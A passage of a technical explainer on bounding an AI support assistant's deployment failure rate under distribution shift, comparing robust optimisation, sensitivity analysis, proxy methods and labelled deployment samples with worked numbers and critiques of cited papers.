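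The method requires the evaluator to observe the relevant variables. Thams and colleagues also warn that if the specified shifts leave out important real changes, the worst case may be too optimistic and create false confidence. For example, query length is easy to record and can shift between sites, but the worst case over a parametric set for length alone still can't exceed 22.5%.

#### Structural equations for bandits

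*Uncertainty Sets for Distributionally Robust Bandits Using Structural Equation Models* (2025) applies a similar idea to bandits, systems that choose an action for each case and then see only that action's reward. Avery, Pendse and Jensen write a linear equation for each variable that shifts, and let its coefficients and noise vary over the ranges they find in subsets of the training data. An optimiser then finds the combination of coefficients and noise with the lowest average reward.

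On simulated data with returns between 0 and 1, the KL ball gave an average worst-case estimate of −86 before truncation at 0. A variant with separate radii for inputs and rewards gave −35. Estimates from the structural equations were very close to the true worst case. On data from an experiment that encouraged people in Michigan to vote, where the shifts were smaller, the KL ball gave 0.10 and the variant gave 0.17. Estimates from the structural equations were again closer to the true worst case.

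The −86 is weak evidence about KL balls in general. A KL ball only reweights the data, so its exact worst case can't be lower than the lowest return in the data. The −86 is lower than that, so it must come at least partly from how the estimate was calculated. The simulation also suited the new method, because it used linear equations and the shifts in the test data were no larger than those in the training data. Avery and colleagues say their strongest assumption is that they can identify the causes of the shifted variables well enough. They tried some wrong graphs, which still gave better estimates than the KL balls on the simulated data. But a hidden confounder can also make the fitted equations change in deployment.

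### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Avery and colleagues argue that standard DRO includes implausible distributions, such as ones with negative ages, and so gives overly conservative evaluations. Thams and colleagues make the same criticism of sets that allow any change in the joint distribution. They add that subpopulations can be implausible too. In their laboratory example, the worst 20% of cases within each group of patients corresponds to a hospital that always tests healthy patients and never tests sick ones.

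In the support example, a KL ball just large enough to contain deployment B gives an upper bound of 23.8% on the failure rate, more than twice B's true rate of 11.1%. The bound is loose because the ball also includes every other shift of the same size. The worst of these changes the distribution only by making failures more frequent, whereas B mostly made queries longer.

Kuhn and colleagues defend the worst-case criterion by citing evidence that many people prefer known risks to unknown ones. This may explain why a buyer wants a worst-case bound, but it doesn't make the worst distribution any more likely. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025) offer a better defence in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*. They show that when the set of distributions is small, DRO approximately adds a penalty to the ordinary expected loss, and that this penalty measures how sensitive the loss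 is to errors in the assumed distribution. The decision-maker can vary the size of the set, see how much average performance is lost for each gain in robustness, and choose a size on that basis.

An evaluator can draw a similar curve for a fixed system by plotting its ceiling against the radius. For the support assistant, the ceiling rises from 10.6% at radius 0 to 21.5% at 0.05 and 29.0% at 0.128. This shows that modest shifts could matter, even if nobody expects the worst distribution to occur. But an evaluator can't tell from the curve which radius describes the next deployment.

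If deployment is in the set, a ceiling of 37.3% is enough for a company that would launch at any failure rate below 40%, but not for one that needs a rate below 20%. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) notes that a guarantee becomes uninformative when even the best decision has a very large worst-case loss. It instead uses regret, the difference between a decision's loss and the loss of the best decision for the conditions that actually occur. Regret can help a buyer choose between assistants that all fail when customers leave out facts, but an assistant with low regret can still have a very high failure rate.

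Making the set smaller would also reduce pessimism, but in deployment A a radius of 0.05 was already too optimistic. Better information about the cases can lower the ceiling without making it too optimistic. If the company recorded the missing fact and defined subpopulations by that fact and query length, deployment A would count as a 20% subpopulation of the test. The ceiling at that share would be 31.0%, two points above the true value, compared with 53.0% for a set defined by whole cases and their outcomes.

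## Bounds indexed by the strength of the hidden variable

A KL ball that contains deployment A has to cover both the longer queries, which the company can see in its logs, and the missing facts, which it can't. Sensitivity analysis takes the visible change from the logs and limits only the hidden one. The limit is a sensitivity parameter, which caps how strongly a hidden variable may act and can't be learned from the test data alone. The analyst calculates the range of possible results for each value of the parameter, then finds the smallest value that would change the decision.

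### A limit on how far failure rates can move

Suppose that, for queries of a given length, the probabilities of failure and of success in deployment each differ from those in the test by at most a factor $G$. If the test failure rate at length $x$ is $p(x)$, the highest rate this allows in deployment is

$$\min\Big\{G\,p(x),\;1-\frac{1-p(x)}{G}\Big\}$$

For the numbers in the running example, the lowest rate is $p(x)/G$. The company averages these limits over the queries in its logs, 60% of which are short and 40% long.

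| $G$ | Lowest failure rate | Highest failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| 2 | 6.6% | 26.2% |
| 2.5 | 5.2% | 32.8% |

With $G=1$, this is importance weighting. With $G=2$, the true failure rate in deployment A, 29.0%, is still above the range. The ceiling reaches 29.0% at $G=2.21$, but the assumption holds for deployment A only if $G$ is at least 2.44, because short queries fail 2.44 times as often there as in the test (16.7% against 6.8%). At $G=2.44$, the ceiling is 31.9%. For deployment B, a $G$ of 1.5 is enough.

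The company can also start from the failure rate it would accept. If it would launch at any rate below 20%, the reweighted forecast of 13.1% supports a launch unless $G$ could exceed 1.53. People who know the customers can then discuss whether a query of the same length might be one and a half times as likely to fail in deployment as in the evaluation. That question is easier to think about than the size of a KL radius.

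### Limits on the odds of treatment

Sensitivity models come from observational studies, in which people receive a treatment for reasons the researcher may not have recorded. The standard model for matched studies, which Paul Rosenbaum proposed in 1987, assumes that if two people are alike on everything recorded, a hidden variable can make one person's odds of treatment at most $\Gamma$ times the other's.

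*Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (Lin, Fogarty and Xu, 2026) applies it to a 1964 study that matched 36,975 heavy smokers to similar nonsmokers. Exactly one man died of lung cancer in 122 of the pairs, and in 110 of those he was the smoker. If smoking had no effect and there were no hidden variable, we'd expect the smoker to be the one who died in about 61. Even if smoking had no effect, a hidden variable that multiplied the odds of smoking by $\Gamma$ could raise the probability that the man who died was the smoker to as much as $\Gamma/(1+\Gamma)$. At $\Gamma=5.6$ that is 85%, or about 104 of the 122 pairs, and 110 is no longer clearly more than chance would produce. A gene would therefore have to multiply the odds of smoking by at least 5.6 to explain away the finding.

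The marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, compares the odds of treatment given the recorded variables with the odds given the recorded and hidden variables together. Their ratio must lie between $1/\Lambda$ and $\Lambda$. An evaluator can use the same model by treating "comes from deployment rather than the test" as the treatment. By Bayes' rule, the ratio is then

$$\frac{Q(U=u\mid X=x)}{P(U=u\mid X=x)}$$

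so $\Lambda$ limits how much a hidden group's share of cases with the same inputs can change. If failure rates within each hidden group stay fixed, the probabilities of failure and success at each $x$ can't change by more than the same factor. The limit $G$ above is therefore the marginal sensitivity model for an analyst who knows nothing else about the hidden variable.

The models assign very different numbers to the same shift. These are the smallest values that contain each deployment:

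| What the parameter limits, among queries of one length | Deployment A | Deployment B |
|---|---|---|
| $\Gamma$: the odds that the key fact is missing | 9 | 3 |
| $\Lambda$: the share of queries with or without the key fact | 6.33 | 2.5 |
| $G$: the probability of failure or success | 2.44 | 1.5 |

An evaluator who borrows "a factor of 2" from another study therefore has to check what the factor multiplied.

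#### When the hidden variable doesn't decide the outcome

If the company correctly guessed that the share of short queries lacking the key fact might grow by a factor of 6.33, and put that number into the formula for the highest failure rate, it would get a ceiling of 61.1%. This ceiling is high because the formula allows for a hidden variable that perfectly separates failures from successes. The missing fact doesn't separate them perfectly, since the assistant still succeeds on 60% of the short queries that lack it. If the company also knew the failure rates with and without the key fact, the same factor would give a ceiling of 31.6%.

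The usual analysis of the smoking study has the same weakness. In the worst case, it assumes that in all 122 pairs the man who died carried a risk gene and his partner didn't. Genetic evidence suggests a much weaker link, with lung cancer risk differing by perhaps 30% between carriers and non-carriers. Lin, Fogarty and Xu therefore treat the hidden variable as random and search for the worst probabilities instead of the worst values. If each man's probability of carrying the gene must lie between 10% and 90%, the factor needed to overturn the finding rises from 5.6 to 14.5.

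The gain is large for a restriction that looks mild, but it depends on a second number that doesn't come from the data. A researcher could choose that number to make a finding look robust. The 10% and 90% limits are easy to defend for a gene with a weak known effect, but they are harder to defend for an unnamed difference between testers and customers.

### A bound based on averages

$\Gamma$ and $\Lambda$ limit the most extreme case. If a hidden variable follows a normal distribution, a few people have extreme values of it, and in a simple logistic model of treatment no finite $\Gamma$ or $\Lambda$ is large enough, however weak the confounding is for everyone else. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021) point out in *Long Story Short* that bounding the bias doesn't require such a strong assumption, and they bound it using averages instead.

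*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) adapts this result to language models. It divides a shift into an observable part, which appears in a model's numerical representation of the text, and an omitted part. The omitted part includes facts outside the text, such as who wrote it, and information that the representation loses. The main assumptions are that the expected loss given both parts is the same in testing and deployment, and that the test and deployment distributions overlap on both parts.

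#### Where the bound comes from

As before, $r_P(x)$ is the average test loss at the observed inputs, $L(x,u)$ is the expected loss given the hidden variable as well, and $w(x)$ is the importance weight. Let $w(x,u)=Q(x,u)/P(x,u)$ be the weight that would correct the whole shift. The error left after reweighting is then exactly

$$R_Q(f)-R_{IW}=\mathbb{E}_P\big[(L(X,U)-r_P(X))\,(w(X,U)-w(X))\big]$$

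The first bracket is the error in the predicted loss from ignoring $U$, and the second is the error in the weight. The estimate is biased only if the two errors tend to occur together. We can rewrite the average as a product:

$$R_Q(f)-R_{IW}=\rho\,C_Y\,C_D\,\sigma\,\nu$$

The evaluator can estimate two of these factors from test results and unlabelled deployment inputs:

$$\sigma^2=\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-r_P(X))^2\big],\qquad \nu^2=\mathbb{E}_P\big[w(X)^2\big]$$

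Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael call $\sigma^2$ fidelity, though a high value means that the observed inputs predict the loss poorly. They call $\nu^2$ overlap, which equals 1 when the observed inputs have the same distribution in evaluation and deployment, and grows as the two distributions diverge.

The other three factors are sensitivity parameters:

$$C_Y^2=\frac{\mathbb{E}_P[(L(X,U)-r_P(X))^2]}{\sigma^2},\qquad C_D^2=\frac{\mathbb{E}_P[w(X,U)^2]-\nu^2}{\nu^2}$$

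$C_Y^2$ is the share of the unexplained variation in the loss that the hidden variable would explain. $C_D$ measures how much the hidden variable would change the weights, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two errors. An analyst who is willing to cap the size of all three gets a ceiling on the deployment risk:

$$R_Q(f)\le R_{IW}+|\rho|\,C_Y\,C_D\,\sigma\,\nu$$

For the support assistant, $\sigma$ is 0.30 and $\nu$ is 1.07. The sensitivity parameters have these true values, which the company wouldn't know:

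| | Deployment A | Deployment B |
|---|---|---|
| $C_Y$ | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| $C_D$ | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| $\rho$ | 0.99 | −0.50 |
| Bias left after reweighting | +15.9 points | −2.0 points |

$C_Y$ is the same in both deployments because it depends only on the assistant and the test. An analyst who knew $C_Y$ and $C_D$ but allowed any correlation would get a ceiling of 29.2% for deployment A, close to the true 29.0%, and a range of 9.1% to 17.1% for deployment B. An analyst willing to guess only $C_D$ can set $C_Y$ and the correlation to their maximum of 1, which gives a ceiling of 51.6% for deployment A.

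#### Two errors in the preprint

The allowance for bias belongs on the "short" objective, which uses only what the evaluator observes, as in the formula above. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael print the bound with the allowance added to the full objective, which includes the omitted variables. But the full objective already equals the deployment risk, and nobody can calculate it without those variables.

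They also define $\rho$ as a squared correlation and then square it again in the bound on the squared bias, whereas Chernozhukov and colleagues use the ordinary correlation. Because squaring a number between 0 and 1 makes it smaller, the printed definition can give a range that is too narrow. In deployment B it would turn the correlation of −0.50 into 0.25 and shrink the range to 12.1–14.1%, which excludes the true rate of 11.1%. Setting $\rho$ to 1 avoids the problem.

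### Experiments with language models

In their main evaluation experiment, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael used the results of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems, to estimate its performance on MATH-Perturb, a set of altered versions of those problems. The simple alterations change surface details such as the numbers, while the hard ones change the reasoning needed to solve the problem. The doubly robust estimate, which corrects only for observed differences, was too high for both kinds, especially the hard problems.

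They then raised the assumed value of $\rho C_Y C_D$ until the bound met GPT-4.1's actual performance. The hard problems required a much larger value than the simple ones. They needed the scored answers from MATH-Perturb to find these values, so the experiment measures the size of an error after the fact. The match doesn't show that an evaluator without those answers would have chosen the right value, because almost any bound that grows with its parameter can be made to meet a known result.

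It's also doubtful that the theory fits this case. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael expected GPT-4.1 to have seen the MATH problems during training but not the altered ones. If so, "the model has seen this problem" is a hidden variable that is always true in the test and never true in deployment. Overlap then fails, as it does for a model that recognises every test, so no finite $C_D$ describes the shift.

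The same experiment compared several ways of representing the text, from word lists to GPT-4.1. For the hard problems, GPT-4.1's representation left the least to omitted variables. Most of the others gave a $\nu^2$ close to 1, as if the hard problems looked just like the originals. An evaluator could easily mistake this for good overlap, when the representation had missed the difference. One word list gave a large negative estimate of $\nu^2$, even though an average of squares cannot be negative. The paper treats this as a possible sign of a severe failure of overlap.

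The remaining experiments trained new models to minimise the bound. The experiment on Amazon product reviews generated labels from ten known language features, hid some of the features at random and repeated this 100 times. The hidden features were known, so the experiment could use the true sensitivity parameters. The advantage of minimising the bound over ordinary doubly robust training grew with the strength of the hidden features.

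For two datasets with real labels, they had to try a range of values for $\rho C_Y C_D$. In EmoBank, annotators rated sentences as positive or negative in tone, and the shift was from sentences whose writers intended a positive tone to sentences whose writers intended a negative one. Performance on the target data improved until $\rho C_Y C_D$ reached about 0.8, then declined. The hate speech experiment used Reddit comments for training and Gab comments for testing, and the gain was largest when $\rho C_Y C_D$ was about 0.06.

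Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael infer that omitted variables are strong in EmoBank and weak in the hate speech data. That seems plausible, since nobody can read a writer's intention directly from a sentence. But in their version of the method for regression and classification, the added term also penalises large model outputs, as ordinary regularisation does, so some of the gain might come from that penalty. The two peaks also differ by a factor of 13, and here too, finding them required labels from the target data.

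### Choosing the strength

An evaluator without those labels needs another basis for setting the sensitivity parameters. A common one is benchmarking, in which the evaluator leaves out a recorded variable, measures how strong a confounder it would have been, and assumes that the hidden variable is no stronger. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael do something similar by comparing a simple representation of the text with a richer one.

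The support company has recorded only query length. If it had left length out, $\rho C_Y C_D$ would have been 0.08. A hidden variable of the same strength would give a ceiling of 15.7%, far below the true rate in deployment A, where the product is 0.50. This comparison is of little use because there is no reason to expect the variable the company happened to record to be as important as the one it didn't.

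Differences between test sites are a more relevant benchmark. Queries of the same length fail up to 1.4 times as often at site 2 as at site 1. Setting $G$ to 1.4 gives a ceiling of 18.3%, which is too low for the same reason as the KL ceiling based on the two sites.

#### Predicting the hidden shift from the visible one

*Beyond Reweighting* measures the hidden shift relative to the visible one. Its data come from two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments, with 680 studies at 65 sites testing 25 hypotheses. For each pair of sites, the analysis predicts the result at one site from the data at the other, using only the participants' characteristics from the site being predicted. Even after adjusting for characteristics such as age, education and political views, prediction intervals meant to contain 95% of the results contained fewer, and sometimes fewer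 than intervals that assumed no shift.

The paper then compares the sizes of the two shifts in standard deviations. In the notation used here, with $K$ recorded variables, they are

$$t_{\text{hidden}}=\frac{\big|\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell-r_P(X)]\big|}{\sigma},\qquad t_{\text{visible}}=\sqrt{\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\frac{(\mathbb{E}_Q[X_k]-\mathbb{E}_P[X_k])^2}{\mathrm{Var}_P(X_k)}}$$

Across hypotheses and regions, the hidden shift was usually smaller than the visible one. Prediction intervals that allowed for a hidden shift as large as the visible one had valid coverage and were much shorter than worst-case intervals. The pattern depends on how one measures the shifts, and some alternative measures without this scaling didn't show it.

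The paper explains the pattern with a model of random shifts, which divides a population into many small, equally likely pieces and randomly makes each piece a little more or less common. The model doesn't single out any variable, so recorded and unrecorded characteristics shift by similar amounts. The measured effect shifts less because part of its variation comes from the random assignment of treatment, which works the same way at every site. An ordinary AI evaluation has no randomised treatment, so this explanation gives less reason to expect the hidden shift to be the smaller one.

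The rule would fail for the support assistant. In deployment A, query length shifts by 0.37 standard deviations, so the rule allows for 11.3 percentage points of hidden bias and gives a ceiling of 24.4%, but the hidden variable actually shifts by 0.53 standard deviations. *Beyond Reweighting* limits its claim to settings where researchers try to keep conditions the same and the only differences come from many small accidents. It says the model may not apply to a change from university students to middle-aged participants, and a change from product experts to ordinary customers is similar.

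The paper also considers intervals for analysts who know the ratio of the two shifts. The company could estimate that ratio from its two sites, where the hidden shift is 1.41 times the visible one. Using this ratio raises the ceiling for deployment A to exactly 29.0%, for the same reason that a straight line through the two sites gave the right forecast. Deployment B lies well inside the range.

### A test against an experiment

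Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, compared a sensitivity analysis with the true effect measured in an experiment. In December 2022 Microsoft switched on a new Windows feature for a random sample of computers, while other users could switch it on themselves. The researchers tried to recover the feature's true effect from these volunteers by adjusting for recorded characteristics of the computers and how people used them.

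They studied two outcomes, whose details Microsoft keeps confidential. For a general measure of performance, careful adjustment removed the bias and matched the experiment. For the outcome that the feature was meant to change, adjustment hardly helped. The adjusted estimate showed the feature cutting the outcome's probability by 54 percentage points, while the experiment showed a cut of 43. Several estimation methods gave similar wrong answers, which suggests that a confounder was missing.

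Young and Dillon then ran a sensitivity analysis based on Chernozhukov and colleagues' method. They calculated a robustness value, the share of the remaining variation in both treatment and outcome that a hidden variable would have to explain to bring the estimated effect to zero. With $\rho$ set to 0.5, the robustness value was 1.3% for the general outcome and about 75% for the targeted one, so the biased estimate appeared far more robust than the correct one.

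This happened because a robustness value depends on the size of the effect. The effect on the general outcome was tiny, so even a weak confounder could have cancelled it. The effect on the targeted outcome was so large that no plausible confounder could have reduced it to zero, and none did. A robustness value measured against zero helps someone who only needs to know whether the feature works, but it doesn't show whether the estimate is accurate. Young and Dillon suggest testing against other thresholds, such as the smallest effect that would justify the treatment's cost. For the support company, the threshold is the 20% failure limit.

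Benchmarking was also misleading. None of the recorded variables predicted the targeted outcome well, so Young and Dillon benchmarked against total device usage, the strongest confounder of the general outcome. A hidden variable as strong as that would have moved the estimate by about one percentage point, but the actual error was 11 points. They recommend checking how well the recorded variables predict the outcome. Among computers with the feature, their best model was barely better than guessing (AUROC 0.54). An evaluator whose recorded variables can't predict failures should be similarly suspicious of a benchmark based on them.

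The adjusted estimates overstated the effect for every group of computers but ranked the groups correctly, much as a benchmark can rank systems correctly while giving the wrong failure rates.

### Where a hidden variable does most damage

Because the bound includes the factor $\nu$, the same hidden variable can cause more bias when the test and deployment distributions overlap less. If only 4% of the test queries were long instead of 24%, each long query would need a weight of 10 to match deployment. With the same failure rates, $\sigma\nu$ would rise from 0.32 to 0.55, so the bound on the bias would be 70% larger for any assumed strength of confounding.

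Namkoong (2026), in *Local Sensitivity Under Transport Restrictions*, derives a related result by asking how fast an estimate changes when outcomes move slightly. Let $\pi(x)$ be the probability that someone scores a case with inputs $x$. The largest effect of a small hidden movement in the outcomes is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{\pi(X)}\Big]}$$

If every case has a 50% chance of being scored, the average inside the root is 2. If a tenth of cases have only a 1% chance and the rest still have a 50% chance, the average is 11.8, and the rarely scored tenth contributes 10 of that. An evaluator with a limited budget would therefore benefit from scoring more of those cases, even before knowing what the hidden variable is. The result concerns small changes in continuous outcomes, so it suits a graded rating better than a pass or fail.

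Some evaluators withhold a corrected estimate when there is too little overlap. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) applies this rule in a method for correcting language models that stand in for consumers in surveys. In experiments that hid some real survey answers, the rule withheld 99 of 12,000 estimates. But the method has no such safeguard against hidden confounding. When simulated people's decisions to respond depended on the answers they would have given, the estimates had a bias of about 0.23, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the truth at most 0.2% of the time. The bias was less than 0.03 in simulations where at least one of the method's two models was correct.

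### Weighing violations by plausibility

Sensitivity analysis usually looks for the smallest violation of its assumptions that would change a conclusion, however odd. In *Bayesian Sensitivity of Causal Inference Estimators under Evidence-Based Priors*, Dhawan, Shen and colleagues (2026) give the unlikely example of a population whose family income rises while its education falls. They build on Gupta and Rothenhäusler's s-value but replace the worst case with an average. The analyst draws possible violations from a prior distribution, keeps those that would reverse the decision, and averages how close they are to the original assumptions.

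Dhawan and colleagues build priors from medical databases, population surveys and earlier studies, and apply the method to diabetes treatments. Their results differed substantially from the worst case and were more useful for identifying which population changes deserved attention. The method works best for variables that someone has already recorded. They acknowledge that the quantities describing hidden confounding are "inherently unobservable", so evidence about them has to come from other studies that measured the confounder or randomised treatment.

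A prior based on the support company's earlier launches would have the same weakness as a KL radius based on them. If those launches all went to experienced customers, the prior would give almost no probability to deployment A.

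## What extra measurement buys: proxies and labelled deployment samples

The bounds on the support assistant's failure rate were wide because nobody had measured how often real users leave out the key fact. The company can narrow the bounds by recording a proxy, an observed variable that carries information about the hidden one, or by scoring a sample of real conversations.

### A signal from users who come back

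Suppose the company records whether a user reopens the conversation within a day, and write $W=1$ if they do. Users reopen 10% of conversations when the key fact was present and 80% when it was missing, and reopening depends on nothing else. The company knows these rates because it phoned a few hundred test users and asked which product version they owned.

In deployment A, users reopen 45% of conversations. If a share $q$ of queries lack the fact, the reopening rate is $0.80\,q + 0.10\,(1-q)$, so

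$$q=\frac{0.45-0.10}{0.80-0.10}=0.50$$

The company still needs the failure rate in each hidden group, which it can work out from the test. Users there reopened 17% of conversations, so the same formula gives a share of 10% without the fact. In total, 10.6% of test queries failed, and 4.7% both failed and led to a reopened conversation. Write $a$ for the share of all test queries that had the fact and failed, and $b$ for the share that lacked it and failed. Then

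$$a+b=10.6\%,\qquad 0.10\,a+0.80\,b=4.7\%$$

The solution is $a=5.4\%$ and $b=5.2\%$. Dividing these by the groups' shares of the test, 90% and 10%, gives failure rates of 6% with the fact and 52% without it. The forecast for deployment A is therefore $0.5\times6\%+0.5\times52\%=29.0\%$, which is the true rate.

Treating $W$ as one more visible input and reweighting the test by query length and reopening together gives 18.9%, which is better than the 13.1% from length alone but still 10 points too low. Many users reopen a conversation even though the fact was present, and some don't reopen it even though the fact was missing. Matching the reopening rate therefore only partly matches the hidden groups, whereas the algebra above corrects for these mismatches.

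The correction relies on four conditions:

- The proxy has to be informative enough. If the two reopening rates were 10% and 20%, an error of one percentage point in the measured rate would change the estimated share $q$ by 10 points.
- Among users in the same hidden group, reopening must be unrelated to the query's length and to whether the assistant failed. Real customers often come back because the answer was wrong, which would violate this.
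- Overlap has to hold for the hidden groups, so each group in deployment must also occur in the test.
- The link between the proxy and the hidden variable has to stay the same.

The last condition can fail without the logs showing it. Suppose ordinary customers give up more easily than testers, so those who left out the fact reopen 60% of conversations instead of 80%. The overall reopening rate falls to 35%, so the company infers that 35.7% of queries lack the fact, and the forecast drops to 22.4%.

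### Telling the two deployments apart

A company with two test sites doesn't have to phone anyone to learn the reopening rates. Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, use a bridge function, which assigns a number $m(w,x)$ to each combination of proxy and input. These numbers have to average out to the right expected loss in every hidden group:

$$\sum_w m(w,x)\,P(W=w\mid U=u)=L(x,u)\quad\text{for every } u$$

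If the link between $W$ and $U$ stays fixed, the same numbers also give the right average for any mixture of the groups. The deployment risk is then

$$R_Q(f)=\sum_x Q(x)\sum_w m(w,x)\,Q(w\mid x)$$

This formula does not contain $U$. The company can find $m$ by looking for the numbers that reproduce the failure rates at both of its sites. Tsai and colleagues developed this method to train new predictors, but an evaluator can apply it to a fixed system by using the system's loss as the outcome.

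| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Deployment A | Deployment B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reopened, short queries | 13.7% | 17.8% | 33.3% | 17.0% |
| Reopened, long queries | 27.5% | 40.0% | 62.5% | 17.0% |
| Failures, short queries | 6.8% | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.5% |
| Failures, long queries | 22.5% | 31.4% | 47.5% | 15.0% |

Between the sites, each percentage-point increase in the reopening rate comes with a rise in failures of 0.5 points on short queries and 0.71 points on long ones. Extrapolating these linear trends to the reopening rates in the deployment logs gives the failure rates in the last two columns, which imply failure rates of 29.0% for deployment A and 11.1% for deployment B. The proxy distinguishes the two deployments because users in A reopen far more conversations than users in B.

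In general, identification requires at least as many sites, and at least as many proxy values, as there are hidden groups. The sites also have to differ enough in their mix of groups. Tsai and colleagues show that no finite number of sites is enough when the hidden variable is continuous, such as a degree of expertise, although they expect the error to shrink as sites are added if the relationships are smooth.

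Sampling error is a practical obstacle because the sites are so similar. With 10,000 queries at each site and 10,000 in the logs, the 95% interval for deployment A is about 3.4 points either way. With 1,000 queries at each site, the difference between the sites' reopening rates on short queries is only about twice its standard error, which is too small to fit a line reliably.

Tsai and colleagues had a similar problem with chest X-rays. They resampled the data so that "no finding" became more or less common among women than among men, and used patients' age as the proxy. They trained on two sources in which the hidden variable was present in 10% and 20% of cases, the same as the shares of missing facts at the company's two sites. The adapted model did no better than comparable models that used only the source data. They suggest that the sources were too few or too similar, given the sampling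 noise.

### Using a proxy only during testing

Reopening is visible only after launch, and some proxies are too expensive to record in deployment at all. Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, need the proxy only in the original data. They also need a "concept", a recorded variable that carries the whole effect of the inputs on the outcome within each hidden group. In medicine this might be a doctor's summary, which stands between the raw record and the diagnosis. From the joint pattern of inputs, concepts, proxies and outcomes, their method recovers the hidden groups, though without names for them. It then adjusts the predictions:

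$$Q(Y\mid X)\;\propto\;\sum_u P(Y\mid X,u)\,P(u\mid X)\,\frac{Q(u)}{P(u)}$$

The last ratio is how much more common each group is in deployment. The method estimates it from the change in the inputs, assuming each group still produces the same inputs.

In one of their simulations, the hidden group made up 10% of the original data and 90% of the new data. An ordinarily trained model had an AUROC of 0.956 on the original data and 0.686 on the new data. Reweighting for covariate shift lowered the AUROC on the new data to 0.327, worse than guessing. The adapted model reached 0.813, and a model trained on labelled data from the new population reached 0.919. Adaptation therefore closed a little over half of the gap between the unadapted model and the one trained on new labels, but the simulation was built to satisfy the method's assumptions. When the proxy was noisy, one version of the method did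 worse than no adaptation.

*Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) drops the concept and requires only a proxy in the training data, or several data sources in place of the proxy. A neural network first learns to predict the proxy from the inputs through a small set of hidden groups, and so estimates the probability of each group for a given input. The method then trains a mixture of experts, which has one predictor per group and weights their outputs by those probabilities. In deployment, only the weights change, to reflect the new shares of the groups.

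In place of the concept, the method assumes that for each hidden group there is some input that makes the group likely, with a probability $\eta$ above one half. The possible error in the estimated probabilities is of the order

$$\frac{1-\eta}{2\eta-1}$$

which is zero when $\eta=1$ and grows without limit as $\eta$ approaches one half. Prashant and colleagues argue that inputs with many informative features will push $\eta$ close to 1. The support company has only query length, and even among long test queries just 25% lack the key fact, so the assumption fails.

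On synthetic data with three hidden groups, the method was 89.6% accurate after the shift, compared with 48.4% for ordinary training. Another task used US census data to predict whether someone's commute takes more than 20 minutes. Californians made up 95% of the training data and New Yorkers 95% of the test data. Accuracy rose from 55.2% to 65.8%, with an artificial proxy that matched the true state 95% of the time. The gain was smaller in the one task with real proxies, which was to predict employment using public insurance and independent living as proxies for disability. Accuracy there was 70.9%, against 67.0% for ordinary training and 70.2% for the best competing method. Prashant and colleagues also compared their method with that of Tsai and colleagues, but used random noise in place of the variable that Tsai's method lacked. The comparison therefore doesn't show which method is better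 when both a proxy and several sources are available.

Both methods that don't use the proxy in deployment estimate the new shares from the inputs alone. For the support assistant, that would mean inferring from 40% long queries that half of all users left out the fact. This is right for deployment A but wrong for deployment B, so not recording the proxy in deployment brings back the original problem.

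#### Proxies that merge different groups

A proxy may also fail to separate hidden groups with different failure rates. Suppose some users leave out the product version and others leave out their account type, and both groups reopen 80% of their conversations. The assistant fails on 40% of queries without the version and 64% of those without the account type. If the two omissions are equally common in the test, the average failure rate across these queries is again 52%. But if everyone who omits a fact in deployment omits the account type, the true overall failure rate is 35%, while the forecast remains 29%.

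In *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026) show that a proxy can be useful even if it only separates classes of hidden values, as long as the data sources mix these classes in sufficiently different ways. Their method chooses which sources to ask an expert about, since each answer costs money. They also assume that differences relevant to the outcome show up between the classes. The two kinds of omission violate that assumption, and nobody can test it directly because the classes are hidden.

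### Scoring a random sample of real conversations

An evaluator who can get labels from deployment needs none of this machinery. If the company picks 200 conversations at random from deployment A and finds out whether each answer was right, it can expect about 58 failures. The 95% interval is

$$29\%\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.29\times0.71}{200}}=29\%\pm6.3\%$$

The interval lies above the company's limit of 20%. In deployment B, 200 labels would give about 11.1% plus or minus 4.4 points, which is below the limit. A few days of labelling can therefore settle a decision that 10,000 test queries could not. As with replayed conversations, the company doesn't need to know anything about $U$.

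Labels are also a check on a proxy. If the reopening rate had fallen from 80% to 60% for users who left out the fact, the proxy's forecast of 22.4% would lie just below the interval around 29%. But samples vary, so 200 labels would reveal the discrepancy only about half the time.

Narrowing the interval to plus or minus one point would take about 7,900 labels, and each label may require a call to the customer.

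#### Adding automatic judgements

Companies often have a language model judge thousands of conversations cheaply, but the judge makes mistakes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a small set of human labels with a large set of automatic predictions, without assuming that the predictions are accurate. In the version given by *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is

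$$\hat R_{PP}=\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}g_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\ell_i-\lambda g_i\big)$$

Here $g$ is the judge's verdict, $\ell$ is the human label, $N$ conversations have only a verdict and $n$ have both. With $\lambda=1$, the formula takes the failure rate according to the judge and adds the average difference between the human labels and the judge's verdicts. The judge's bias appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels for any fixed $\lambda$, however inaccurate the judge is.

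The quality of the judge determines how much precision the company gains. For yes-or-no verdicts and $\lambda=1$, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance, which we can write as

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}+\frac{d-(p-\theta)^2}{n}$$

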